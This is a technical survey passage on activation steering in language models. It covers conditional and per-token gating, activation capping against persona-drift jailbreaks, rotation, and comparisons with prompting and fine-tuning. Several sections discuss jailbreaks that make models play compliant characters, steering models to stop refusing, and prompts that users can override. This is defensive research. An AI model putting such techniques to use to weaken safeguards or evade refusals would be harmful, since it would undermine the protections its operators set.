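Ong and colleagues scored 67 behaviours. Protecting 66 of them by removing their directions from the steering vector would leave 58% of its length if those directions were orthogonal to one another and each had a cosine of 0.1 with the vector. With cosines of 0.12, 22% would remain. Real behaviours share directions, so the loss might be smaller, but the target behaviour may depend on some of the shared directions.

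KL-then-steer does not need a list of behaviours to protect, because it compares the complete outputs of the steered and unsteered models on ordinary prompts and so covers any behaviour that appears in them. This suits a vector against jailbreaks, which an operator wants to have no effect on ordinary questions. It would not suit a vector for conciseness, because the operator wants shorter answers to ordinary questions and the training would teach the model to keep them long.

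## Steering only where and as much as needed

An operator can also limit when steering happens or how strong it is, without changing the vector or the model. If a program steers only one prompt in ten, the model processes the other nine normally. The difficulty is picking the right prompts or tokens to steer. Most of the evidence concerns toxicity, honesty and refusal, which need steering on only some prompts.

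### Deciding from the prompt

In 2024, Bruce W. Lee and colleagues introduced conditional activation steering, which uses two vectors. The steering vector v changes the behaviour, and a condition vector c decides whether the program steers at all. If h_p is the model's activation on the prompt and θ is a threshold, the rule is

h' = h + αv if cos(h_p, c) > θ, and h' = h otherwise

An operator could use this gate to strengthen refusals only on prompts that resemble harmful requests.

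Siu and colleagues added a gate of this kind to the methods in SteeringSafety. They also dropped their usual limit on how far steering may shift next-token probabilities on ordinary instructions, so the gate was the only safeguard against side effects. When they steered models to stop refusing, the gated versions worked as well as steering with no safeguard, and entanglement was close to its level under the usual limit. For hallucination, gated steering was typically the most effective option and added only a little entanglement.

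The gate did worse on the bias tests, where it opened too often because the prompts look much like the ordinary instructions used to calibrate it.

One Llama-3.1-8B result was much worse than these averages. With gated steering against intrinsic hallucination, the model answered some harmful requests it would normally refuse, became far more biased in its explicit judgements and did worse on moral dilemmas. A gated model is identical to the unsteered one when the gate stays shut, so the gate must have opened on prompts unrelated to the target. An operator can easily check for this by recording how often the gate opens on each test.

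### Deciding token by token

A gate on the prompt treats the whole answer alike, although perhaps only a few words of it need changing. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, give each token its own strength between 0 and 1. With an ordinary steering vector, their rule is

h' = h + g(h) λv, where g(h) = σ(w · h + b)

Here λ is the overall strength, and g is a linear classifier that estimates how much the activation resembles those from unwanted text. If λ is 2 and the classifier scores one token 0.1 and another 0.9, the program adds 0.2v to the first and 1.8v to the second.

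The researchers trained a classifier for each steered layer on 32 toxic and 32 neutral sentences. They had no labels for which words made a sentence toxic, so they averaged the activations over each sentence. A classifier with thousands of weights could separate 64 examples perfectly by chance, so they first reduced each average to five principal components.

They then compared methods at the strength that lowered toxicity most without raising perplexity on Wikipedia text by more than 5% or reducing MMLU accuracy by more than 3%. The first three columns of numbers are toxicity scores, in per cent.

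| Method | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen2.5-7B | MMLU, Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 25.5 | 18.5 | 29.4 | 74.19 |
| Contrastive vector | 13.7 | 4.5 | 14.2 | 73.05 |
| The same vector, per-token strength | 8.6 | 3.5 | 9.8 | 73.02 |
| Conditional activation steering | 11.5 | 14.1 | 11.1 | 74.27 |
| AlphaSteer | 11.4 | 6.9 | 16.3 | 72.72 |

Per-token strength lowered toxicity further on all three models, but at this setting it reduced the 7-billion-parameter model's MMLU accuracy as much as the plain vector did. An operator could instead use the gate to match the plain vector's toxicity score and keep more accuracy, and Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues report that this held across the range of strengths they tried. They also report a better overall trade-off than conditional activation steering. On Qwen2.5-7B, though, conditional activation steering reached 11.1%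 toxicity with no loss on MMLU, and some operators would prefer that to the gate's 9.8% with a loss of 1.2 points.

If the classifier cannot distinguish the two kinds of text, its output stays near 0.5 and the method becomes ordinary steering at half strength. The researchers consider this an advantage, because steering with a useless classifier is then no worse than steering without one. A confidently wrong classifier is a bigger problem, because it causes the method to steer the wrong tokens at full strength.

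Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, used a sharp threshold and much larger models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.6-27B. They gave the models system prompts that told them to be dishonest or dismissive, and steered them back towards honesty or compassion. With v scaled to length one, each token has a reading ρ = h · v. A classifier sets a boundary m, and the program leaves every token at or above m alone. Below m, it follows one of two rules:

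- **Set target:** h' = h + (s − ρ)v, which moves every such token to the same reading s.
- **Mirror:** h' = h + 2α(m − ρ)v, which moves a token further the further it is below the boundary.

The rules differ most for tokens just below the boundary. Suppose m = 0, s = 5 and α = 1:

| Reading before | After set target | Distance moved | After mirror | Distance moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
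| −0.1 | 5 | 5.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| −4 | 5 | 9 | 4 | 8 |

Adding a fixed vector to every token lowered the Llama model's scores on all three tests of general ability. The mirror rule preserved ability best, and the set-target rule did nearly as well, except when it steered Llama towards honesty. In that case, tokens from ordinary prompts had readings near or below the boundary, so the rule strongly pushed many tokens that needed little or no steering.

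But the set-target rule also improved honesty more, raising Llama's score on the MASK honesty benchmark from 53.6% to 81.2%, compared with 75.5% for the mirror rule. In conversations of five to ten turns, uniform steering made the model repeat itself most and the mirror rule least. A single-question test would not reveal this side effect.

### Comparing gates at the same budget

A gate can appear precise only because it steers less. *Right Token, Right Time* (Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues, 2026) removed this advantage by letting every gate steer up to the same share of tokens. All the gates used the same strength and the same steering vector, built from ten sparse autoencoder features. The experiments steered pretrained versions of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B away from toxicity and towards fear or sadness.

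The simplest baseline picks tokens at random. Two others pick tokens where the model is uncertain about the next token. The first of the researchers' own gates, contrastive feature projection, steers a token if its projection onto the wanted direction is below a threshold. They set the threshold so that the gate uses exactly its budget.

Their second gate also takes recent tokens into account. Let ŝ_t be the reading at token t in standard deviations from its usual value, and s* the level the operator wants. The gate computes the current shortfall e_t, a running average of shortfalls ē_t, and a probability of steering p_t:

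e_t = s* − ŝ_t

ē_t = (1 − β) ē_{t−1} + β e_t

p_t = p₀ + κ_p e_t + κ_i ē_t, limited to the range from 0 to 1

The researchers set β = 0.2, κ_p = 1 and κ_i = 0.2, and adjusted p₀ to meet the budget. Suppose p₀ = 0 and the current shortfall is 0.5. If recent tokens fell short by the same amount, the running average is 0.5 and the gate steers with a probability of 60%. If recent tokens were on target, the average is 0.1 and the probability is 52%. A lasting shortfall therefore gets more steering than a brief one, though the difference is modest with these settings.

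At the smallest budgets, both gates changed the target behaviour two to three times as much as the random and uncertainty-based gates. For steering towards an emotion, the gate with memory achieved 89% to 92% of the effect of steering every token at a moderate budget of about half the tokens. The table shows how steering against toxicity affected Gemma's answers to harmless instructions. Two judge models compared each answer with the unsteered model's, and a share above 50% means the judge preferred the steered answers.

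| Tokens steered | Perplexity | Preferred by GPT-5 mini | Preferred by Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.0 | | |
| All | 41.2 | 43.2% | 44.9% |
| Half, at random | 30.2 | 50.1% | 52.3% |
| Half, lowest readings | 24.5 | 57.1% | 56.4% |
| Half, gate with memory | 23.9 | 56.2% | 55.6% |

Choosing well which tokens to steer removed most of the damage to fluency, but it helped less when the target conflicted with the task. For steering towards fear, GPT-5 mini judged the steered answers better in only 46.9% of comparisons when the first gate was used and 44.6% when the second was used, although both did better than steering every token (38.4%).

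The memory contributed little. In a separate toxicity test at the same budget, a gate with a constant probability lowered the toxicity score by 0.12, one that reacted only to the current token lowered it by 0.21, and the full gate with memory lowered it by 0.24. The last two figures each varied by about 0.02 between runs.

Two gates that steer the same number of tokens may also steer them by different total amounts. The program kept each steered activation's component along v between 0 and 40, and the strength for fear on Gemma was 30. Without a separate correction that restores the activation's length, a token at 5 would move 30 units, while one at 25 would move only 15 before reaching the limit. A gate that picks tokens with low readings may therefore move each one farther, which could explain part of its advantage over choosing tokens at random. Comparing the gates at equal total distance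 moved would show how large that part is.

### A floor under the Assistant persona

Activation capping does without a separate classifier and limits the activation itself. Lu and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, developed it to stop chat models from drifting out of their usual helpful character. The Assistant Axis is a difference-of-means vector that points from a model's role-play towards its answers as itself. With v as a unit vector along this axis and τ as the limit, the rule is

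h' = h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0)

The cap sets a minimum, despite its name. If τ is 10, an activation with a component of 12 stays as it is, and one with a component of 7 rises to 10. A fixed steering vector would add the same amount to both.

Lu and colleagues set τ at the 25th percentile of components in a large collection of answers, some given in the model's own character and some while playing a role. To get a useful effect, they had to cap several neighbouring layers at once (layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen3-32B, and 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B). The 25th percentile is close to the average for ordinary Assistant answers, so the cap probably also acts on a fair number of ordinary tokens, but it moves them only slightly.

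It should act most in the kinds of conversation that move the model away from its Assistant character. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, models stayed near the Assistant end of the axis when they helped with code or writing. They drifted away when users discussed emotional problems or pressed them about their own consciousness, even though the users weren't trying to jailbreak them.

The researchers tested capping on 1,100 jailbreaks that tell the model to play a character who would comply. Capping cut harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on four benchmarks, which cover instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Some settings improved a few scores. Without steering, the jailbreaks worked 65% to 89% of the time, depending on the model, so a 60% cut would leave roughly a quarter to a third of them working.

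These figures may be slightly optimistic, because Lu and colleagues chose the layers and the limit based on results from the same jailbreaks and benchmarks. The benchmarks also don't test fiction and role-play, which capping seems most likely to harm. Requests to write in a particular author's voice were among the messages that moved models away from the Assistant end, so a cap would also act on a novelist's request for a convincing villain. Comparing fiction and role-play with the cap on and off would show whether the writing suffers.

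Whether a component is unusually low also depends on the language. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) computed the axis separately in 31 languages for Qwen3-32B. Two English versions of the axis had a cosine similarity of 0.969, compared with 0.911 between English and Spanish and 0.378 between English and Swahili. The model's ordinary activations were above the English limit in English but below it in all 30 other languages.

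A cap calibrated on English would therefore change ordinary answers in every other language Yoo and colleagues tested, and would move activations furthest in languages with little text on the web. They did not run the cap in those languages, so how much the answers would change is unknown. An operator could calibrate a separate limit, and perhaps a separate axis, for each language.

### Changing the angle without the length

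Adding a vector changes both the direction and the length of an activation, and a single α controls both changes. In two dimensions, let v = (1, 0) and α = 10:

| Activation | Length | Angle to v | After addition | New length | New angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 10) | 10 | 90° | (10, 10) | 14.1 | 45° |
| (0, 20) | 20 | 90° | (10, 20) | 22.4 | 63° |
| (−6, 8) | 10 | 127° | (4, 8) | 8.9 | 63° |

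The same push turns a long activation less than a short one, and it can shorten an activation that starts out pointing away from v. Rotation turns every activation to a chosen angle φ and keeps its length:

h' = |h| (cos φ · v + sin φ · u)

where v has length one and u is the unit vector along the part of h that is perpendicular to v. At 45 degrees, (0, 10) becomes (7.1, 7.1), which still has a length of 10.

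Proponents of rotation argue that a concept depends on an activation's direction, and that an unusual length could push the model into a state that did not occur in training. A June 2026 study tested this argument by training linear classifiers to detect truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity from the activations of seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. An activation's length carried almost no information about these concepts. Classifiers given only the length did little better than chance, while those given activations rescaled to the same length did about as well as those given the originals.

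Length still affected the quality of the text. The researchers compared rotation with an addition that gives each token the same final angle, so the results differ only in length. To reach a cosine of 0.7 with v, rotation turns (0, 10) into (7, 7.1), while addition turns it into (9.8, 10). When steering was weak, rotation changed the target behaviour more than addition did. But rotation consistently damaged fluency and MMLU scores more, and when steering was strong, it raised perplexity much more. At a cosine of 0.7, making activations 20% longer than the originals gave the lowest perplexity in every split of the data.

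The example suggests a reason. Rotation shrinks the rest of the activation from 10 to 7.1, while addition leaves it at 10. Later blocks rescale the stream before processing it, so at first they receive the same mixture with either method. But the output they add back is about the same size in both cases, so it changes a shorter activation proportionally more. The researchers similarly suggest that a longer activation may have more room for the new concept alongside the existing context.

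Activation lengths vary even before steering, typically by 10% to 15% in the middle layers of Llama and Qwen models and by much more in Gemma models. An operator should therefore treat angle and length as two separate settings. In their comparison of gates, Eshraghi and colleagues restored the original length of every steered activation, and this correction may have caused some of the damage they saw when they steered every token.

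### When steering does act

None of these methods separates the target from whatever else is in the vector. If a vector for conciseness also contains formality, a gate makes fewer answers formal, but every answer it steers still becomes both more concise and more formal. Rotation has the same problem, because turning an activation towards v also turns it towards any direction that overlaps with v.

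Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues steered a model away from bananas, as a harmless stand-in for toxic content. Given the opening of a fairy tale, the model with an ordinary contrastive vector switched to writing about computer code, while the gated version continued the tale even at twice the steering strength. In a passage about a monkey that eats bananas, the gate correctly found where to steer, but the vector still made the model write, nonsensically, that the monkey lived in a text file.

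Average scores can hide this kind of damage. If a gate opens on a fraction q of a test's prompts and steering changes their average score by d, the average for the whole test changes by qd. A vector that lowers scores by 20 points on the prompts it steers will lower the test average by only 1 point if the gate opens for 5% of prompts. Researchers who test a gated method should therefore also report side effects for the steered prompts alone.

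Gating is better suited to targets that require steering on few tokens, such as reducing toxicity, because a good gate leaves most tokens unsteered. An operator who wants concise answers wants them on nearly every prompt, so a gate would rarely turn the steering off, and the losses of initiative and examples that Ong and colleagues measured would probably remain. Nobody has yet measured how gating changes a matrix like theirs. The token-level studies scored fluency, knowledge and general answer quality, so they provide little evidence about side effects on particular behaviours.

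The detector can also fail on the requests an operator needs it to catch. A gate that strengthens refusals has to recognise harmful requests from their activations, but Goyal and Daumé found that jailbreaks produce activations much closer to those of harmless requests. Lowering the threshold catches more jailbreaks but also steers more harmless prompts. The right threshold depends on which error is worse and how much damage the vector does when applied by mistake. An operator who first repairs the vector, for example with constrained ablation, can let the gate open more often.

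## Steering compared with prompting and fine-tuning

An operator can also change a model's behavior by writing an instruction in the prompt or fine-tuning the model. Both methods have side effects too. Steering is worth the extra work only if it gives more control with the same side effects, or does something these simpler methods can't.

### Prompting as the method to beat

AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Wu and colleagues, compared steering methods with prompting on 500 concepts. For each concept, a language model wrote an instruction to work the concept into the answer, and the benchmark placed this instruction before the question. Prompting scored higher than every steering method tested at the time.

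Later methods narrowed the gap, and at least one closed it. A-PSR, which Heyman and Vandeputte published in 2026, learns to imitate a prompt's effect by steering at every layer, with a strength that varies from token to token. Yang and colleagues measured how far several methods raised the AxBench score, which runs from 0 to 2, on English instructions:

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
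| A-PSR | 0.95 | 1.18 |
| Prompt written by a model | 0.84 | 1.03 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| RePS | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| Difference of means | 0.22 | 0.35 |

A-PSR's lead depends on having enough training data. These results used 144 example texts per concept. In a separate test with only 24, A-PSR gained less than the prompt, which needs no examples (0.63 versus 0.79 on the smaller model, and 0.91 versus 1.06 on the larger one).

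### How SteerScope adds up side effects

The AxBench score covers only two kinds of side effect, irrelevant answers and poor fluency. Yang and colleagues built SteerScope, released in October 2026, to measure more kinds. It compares 19 steering methods, two kinds of prompting and two kinds of fine-tuning on the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B.

SteerScope has 15 metrics. One measures how clearly an answer expresses the target concept, on a scale from 0 to 2. Eleven measure side effects:

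- relevance to the instruction and fluency, which GPT-4o-mini scores from 0 to 2
- accuracy on MMLU, on easy mathematics problems, on a set of language-understanding tasks and on TruthfulQA
- compliance with precise formatting instructions
- two measures of social bias
- the attack success rate and the share of harmless requests refused

The remaining three cover performance in other languages, the amount of training data a method needs, and how much its results depend on which examples it gets.

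To combine the eleven side effects, SteerScope divides each change by the range of its scale and takes the average:

composite = (1/11) Σ_j (unsteered score_j − steered score_j) / range_j

For bias, attack success and false refusals, where a lower score is better, the term is the steered score minus the unsteered score. Suppose steering lowers relevance by 0.4 points on its two-point scale, lowers MMLU accuracy by 5 percentage points, raises attack success by 11 points and reduces false refusals by 3 points. The four terms are 0.20, 0.05, 0.11 and −0.03. If the other scores don't change, the composite is 0.33/11, or 0.03.

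This composite average can hide a serious problem, because an 11-point rise in harmful answers adds only 0.01 to it, and an improvement elsewhere can cancel that increase. The entanglement score in SteeringSafety squares each change, so gains can't offset losses. An operator worried about one behaviour should check the score for that behaviour.

### No free gain over the prompt

On both models, no steering method expressed the concept more strongly than the model-written prompt without also getting a worse composite score. At the setting with its best AxBench score, A-PSR raised concept expression by 1.20 points on the smaller model and 1.30 on the larger one, but it worsened the eleven side-effect scores by an average of 11% and 12% of their ranges, respectively.

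Some steering methods make the model express the concept more strongly than the prompt does, and an operator who needs that extra strength may accept the side effects. But when steering is only about as strong as the prompt, it can have worse side effects. On Gemma-2-2B, RePS raised concept expression by 0.92 points and the prompt by 0.96, but RePS lowered relevance by 0.48 points and the prompt by only 0.11.

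Yang and colleagues suggest that trained interventions have a better trade-off than computed directions because training uses feedback from the task, whereas averaging to compute a direction does not directly limit what else changes. On Gemma-2-2B, a few interventions at low strength even raised accuracy on MMLU, which was unrelated to their target. Reversing the vector removed the gain or turned it into a loss, so the effect depended on the vector's direction and not just its size.

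Interventions built from English examples often keep their effect in other languages, but their side effects tend to be larger there. The table shows changes on Gemma-2-2B relative to the unsteered model in the same language. Each cell gives the English result, then the average for Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish.

| Method | Gain in concept expression | Loss of relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by a model | 0.96, 1.03 | 0.11, 0.20 |
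| LoRA fine-tuning | 1.08, 1.12 | 0.30, 0.47 |
| A-PSR | 1.31, 1.34 | 0.48, 0.58 |
| RePS | 0.92, 0.89 | 0.48, 0.82 |
| Difference of means | 0.31, 0.31 | 0.27, 0.61 |

Of the 13 methods that worked well enough in English to compare, 11 lost more relevance in the other languages than in English. Those 13 include prompting and fine-tuning, so the problem isn't specific to steering. It was just as common on Gemma-2-9B, where it affected 14 of 15 methods. An operator who tests a vector only in English can therefore find that it works and still underestimate its side effects in other languages.

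### Weights, layers and old models

Equal weights for the eleven side effects are arbitrary, so Yang and colleagues recalculated the composite with a million random sets of weights. For each set, they checked whether any other method had both stronger concept expression and a lower composite than the prompt. When every set of weights was equally likely, no method did in 99.8% of draws on the smaller model and 99.9% on the larger one. When most of the weight fell on a few metrics, the figures were 89% and 92%. The result therefore does not depend on equal weighting, although an operator with one overriding concern could still find a steering method better suited to that concern.

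SteerScope doesn't test initiative or giving examples, and reweighting can't add them. Its targets also differ from most behaviours studied in this field. They are concepts from a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, which the model has to mention even where they don't fit. A user can ask for that in one sentence, but traits such as sycophancy, which SteerScope doesn't test as targets, may be harder to control with an instruction.

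The choice of layer probably also favoured the prompt. The single-layer steering methods all used layer 20, which is 77% of the way through Gemma-2-2B. In AxBench, the difference-of-means vector did much better at layer 10 of that model. But the prompt also did better than steering on Gemma-2-9B, where layer 20 is only about halfway through, so a late layer can't explain the whole result.

Both models date from 2024. Newer models may follow instructions better, which would help prompting, but they may also respond better to steering. The prompt and A-PSR both scored higher on the 9-billion-parameter model than on the 2-billion one, and A-PSR's lead on the AxBench score grew slightly. Results from two models in one family can't show which method will benefit more from further progress. Repeating SteerScope on a current open-weight model would be more informative than testing more methods on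 these two.

### What steering can do that a prompt can't

The usual argument for steering is that an operator can raise its strength, α, by a small amount, whereas the effect of changing an instruction from "be brief" to "be very brief" is hard to predict. Wang and colleagues, who developed Steering Target Atoms, compared steering with prompting on the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B. Without intervention, the model resisted 70.4% of attacks. With up to 16 safe or unsafe examples in the prompt, this figure ranged only from 58.8% to 83.4%, and adding examples didn't always move it in the intended direction. Steering produced a much wider range, but some of that range required strengths that made the text incoherent.

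They also built a vector from the difference between one long and one short chain of thought. Adjusting its strength lengthened or shortened a 7-billion-parameter model's reasoning on school mathematics problems while maintaining accuracy. The effect of strength isn't always this orderly, as Hewitt's vector for four different tasks showed.

Steering compared most favorably with prompting on safety. The table gives results for the same Gemma model, with one prompt written by people and one by a language model.

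| Method | Safety | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.89 | 72.06 | 75.66 |
| Prompt written by people | 88.58 | 71.07 | 74.83 |
| Prompt written by a model | 87.24 | 70.79 | 75.66 |
| Contrastive vector | 95.12 | 70.77 | 75.21 |

The vector improved safety by 11 points and the better prompt by about 5, with similar losses in accuracy. This seems to contradict SteerScope, but the safety test consists largely of jailbreaks, which users write to override the developer's instructions. A prompt is a weak defence against jailbreaks because a user can tell the model to ignore it, and users can't override a vector this way. The comparison also leaves out over-refusal.

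### Turning a prompt into a vector

A vector might beat a prompt simply because someone wrote a poor prompt. To rule this out, Wang and colleagues converted prompts into vectors. They ran the model on a prompt followed by a space, and again on the space alone, and recorded the activation at the space each time. If h(p) is the activation after prompt p and h(∅) the activation without it, the vector is

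v_p = h(p) − h(∅)

The steering vector was this difference, either unfiltered or filtered with Steering Target Atoms. One of the prompts was an instruction to be a responsible AI system and avoid harmful or misleading content. Both versions of the vector made the model significantly more resistant to jailbreaks than the original prompt did. Using the average activation over the whole prompt as the vector was simpler, but it badly damaged the model's general abilities.

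Wang and colleagues explain the result with attention. Earlier work suggests that jailbreaks succeed partly by drawing attention away from the harmful part of a request. With the converted vector, the model's attention to the harmful question was higher than with the prompt and varied less across attacks. They suggest that a prompt's signal may fade as it passes through the layers, while a vector is added at full strength at one layer. The attention measurements fit this explanation, but they would look much the same if the vector pushed the model more strongly towards caution.

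That possibility is the main weakness of the experiment. The experimenter sets the vector's strength directly, whereas a prompt's effect depends on its wording. A fairer test would first adjust the vector's strength until it changed the answers to ordinary harmful requests as much as the prompt did, then try the jailbreaks. It would also count refusals of harmless requests at that strength.

The experiment covers one model, two prompts and one goal. Because of limits on input length and computing power, it compares steering only with prompts containing at most 16 examples, although many-shot attacks use 128 or 256 and have much larger effects. The experiment is good evidence that a vector can resist attack better than the corresponding instruction, but it provides little evidence about ordinary use, where nobody is trying to cancel the instruction.

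### Steering while the model is being trained

Steering can also make fine-tuning safer. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues studied character traits such as malice, sycophancy and a tendency to invent facts in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. A language model uses a short description of a trait to write pairs of opposing system prompts and a set of questions. The persona vector is a difference-of-means vector computed from the answers.

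Fine-tuning can accidentally make a model more malicious or sycophantic. Training on answers with mistakes in mathematics or medicine, for example, had this effect. The researchers compared two remedies that use the same steering vector. One subtracts the vector while the finished model answers questions. The other, called preventative steering, adds it only during fine-tuning.

Pushing a model towards malice during training can prevent it from learning malice. Suppose the training examples would normally shift the model's activations 4 units along the malice vector v. If the program already adds 4v during training, the model can fit the examples without learning that shift, and changing the weights in that direction would do little to reduce the loss. When training ends, the program stops adding the vector, so the push towards malice disappears.

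Both remedies reduced the unwanted traits. Subtracting the vector after training also lowered MMLU accuracy, more so at higher strengths, while preventative steering preserved it better. One likely reason is that subtracting a vector during use disturbs every answer, whereas a model trained with preventative steering runs without intervention. KL-then-steer also adds vectors during training, but it aims to make the model tolerate them later.

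Only someone who controls the training and knows which traits to guard against can use preventative steering. MMLU is also a narrow measure of harm. Scoring both kinds of model on the 67 behaviours in Ong and colleagues' matrix would show whether preventative steering protects behaviour as well as knowledge.

### A weight edit that is also steering

*Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh et al., November 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had improved a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, by editing 0.016% of its weights without training. Before the edit, the small model often got stuck repeating itself, and it scored 7.9% on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems. Afterwards it scored 48.1%. The paper presented this as a new way to optimise networks. *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"* (Wang, Hsu et al., 2026) replied that the edit is a special case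 of activation steering.

Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, sets out the algebra. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, each with a productive and a looping version of the same reasoning, and computed an ordinary difference-of-means vector from them. Call it u, scaled to length one. Astra then changed the output weights w_j of 64 MLP neurons in each of two layers:

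w_j' = w_j − 6 (u · w_j) u

The block's output therefore changes by

−6 [Σ_j a_j (u · w_j)] u

where a_j is the activation of neuron j and the sum covers the 64 edited neurons. This is a fixed direction u times a number that depends on the current activations. Suppose one edited neuron has an activation of 2 and u · w_j = 0.5, so that it normally adds 1 unit along u. The edit contributes −6 units, and the neuron now adds −5. On a token where the neuron is inactive, it still adds nothing.

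Editing a model's weights so that it adds a multiple of the vector u to its activations has the same side effects as leaving the weights alone and adding the same multiple at the same place while the model runs. For any given prompt, the later layers receive the same input either way.

Treating the edit as steering also suggested ways to improve it. Wang, Hsu and colleagues trained the part that sets how strongly to push and got better results with the same direction. Barry chose the neurons by linear programming, a standard optimisation method. The program required a minimum push on tokens from loops and allowed only a small one on tokens from productive reasoning, which limits side effects directly. The resulting edit matched Astra's on mathematics (51.7% against 50.9% on MATH-500 in Barry's tests) while changing an eighth as many weights.

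Some fine-tuning reduces to adding a constant vector. Syed (2026), in *A Bias in Disguise*, trained between 140 and 139,750 weights of the same Qwen model on its own correct answers. With a limit of 4,096 tokens per answer, accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 15.4% to between 39.0% and 45.5%. Training mainly changed the weights applied to inputs that hardly vary from token to token. If such an input stays near a value c, changing its weights by a vector d adds about cd to the residual stream at every token, just as a steering vector would. Adding three fixed vectors to the original model matched the accuracy of changing only the weights for those inputs.

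LoRA, the fine-tuning method in SteerScope, is similar in structure to steering. It adds the product of two small matrices, BA, to the weights, so an input x produces an extra output B(Ax). That output is a mixture of the columns of B, in proportions that depend on x. SteerScope's version has rank 4 and acts on attention outputs at four layers, which amounts to input-dependent steering along four directions per layer. Adjustable strength isn't unique to steering, because an operator can also scale a weight change. Syed, for example, applied a weight edit at half strength.

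The equivalence is this simple only when the edited weights write directly to the residual stream. Changing a neuron's input weights alters when the neuron activates, and changing an attention head's query weights alters which tokens it attends to. Neither change is generally the same as adding a few fixed directions. Full fine-tuning changes all of these weights at once.

The Qwen result is also a reason to try the simplest remedy first, which here is switching on the model's long reasoning mode, normally off. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) reports an independent test in which the unedited model scored 44% to 52% on the same problems with that mode on. Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, points out that the original experiment did not compare the edit with different sampling settings or ordinary directional ablation. On Gemma 3 270M, which rarely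 loops, Astra's edits raised the mathematics score from 6.8% to at most 7.7%.
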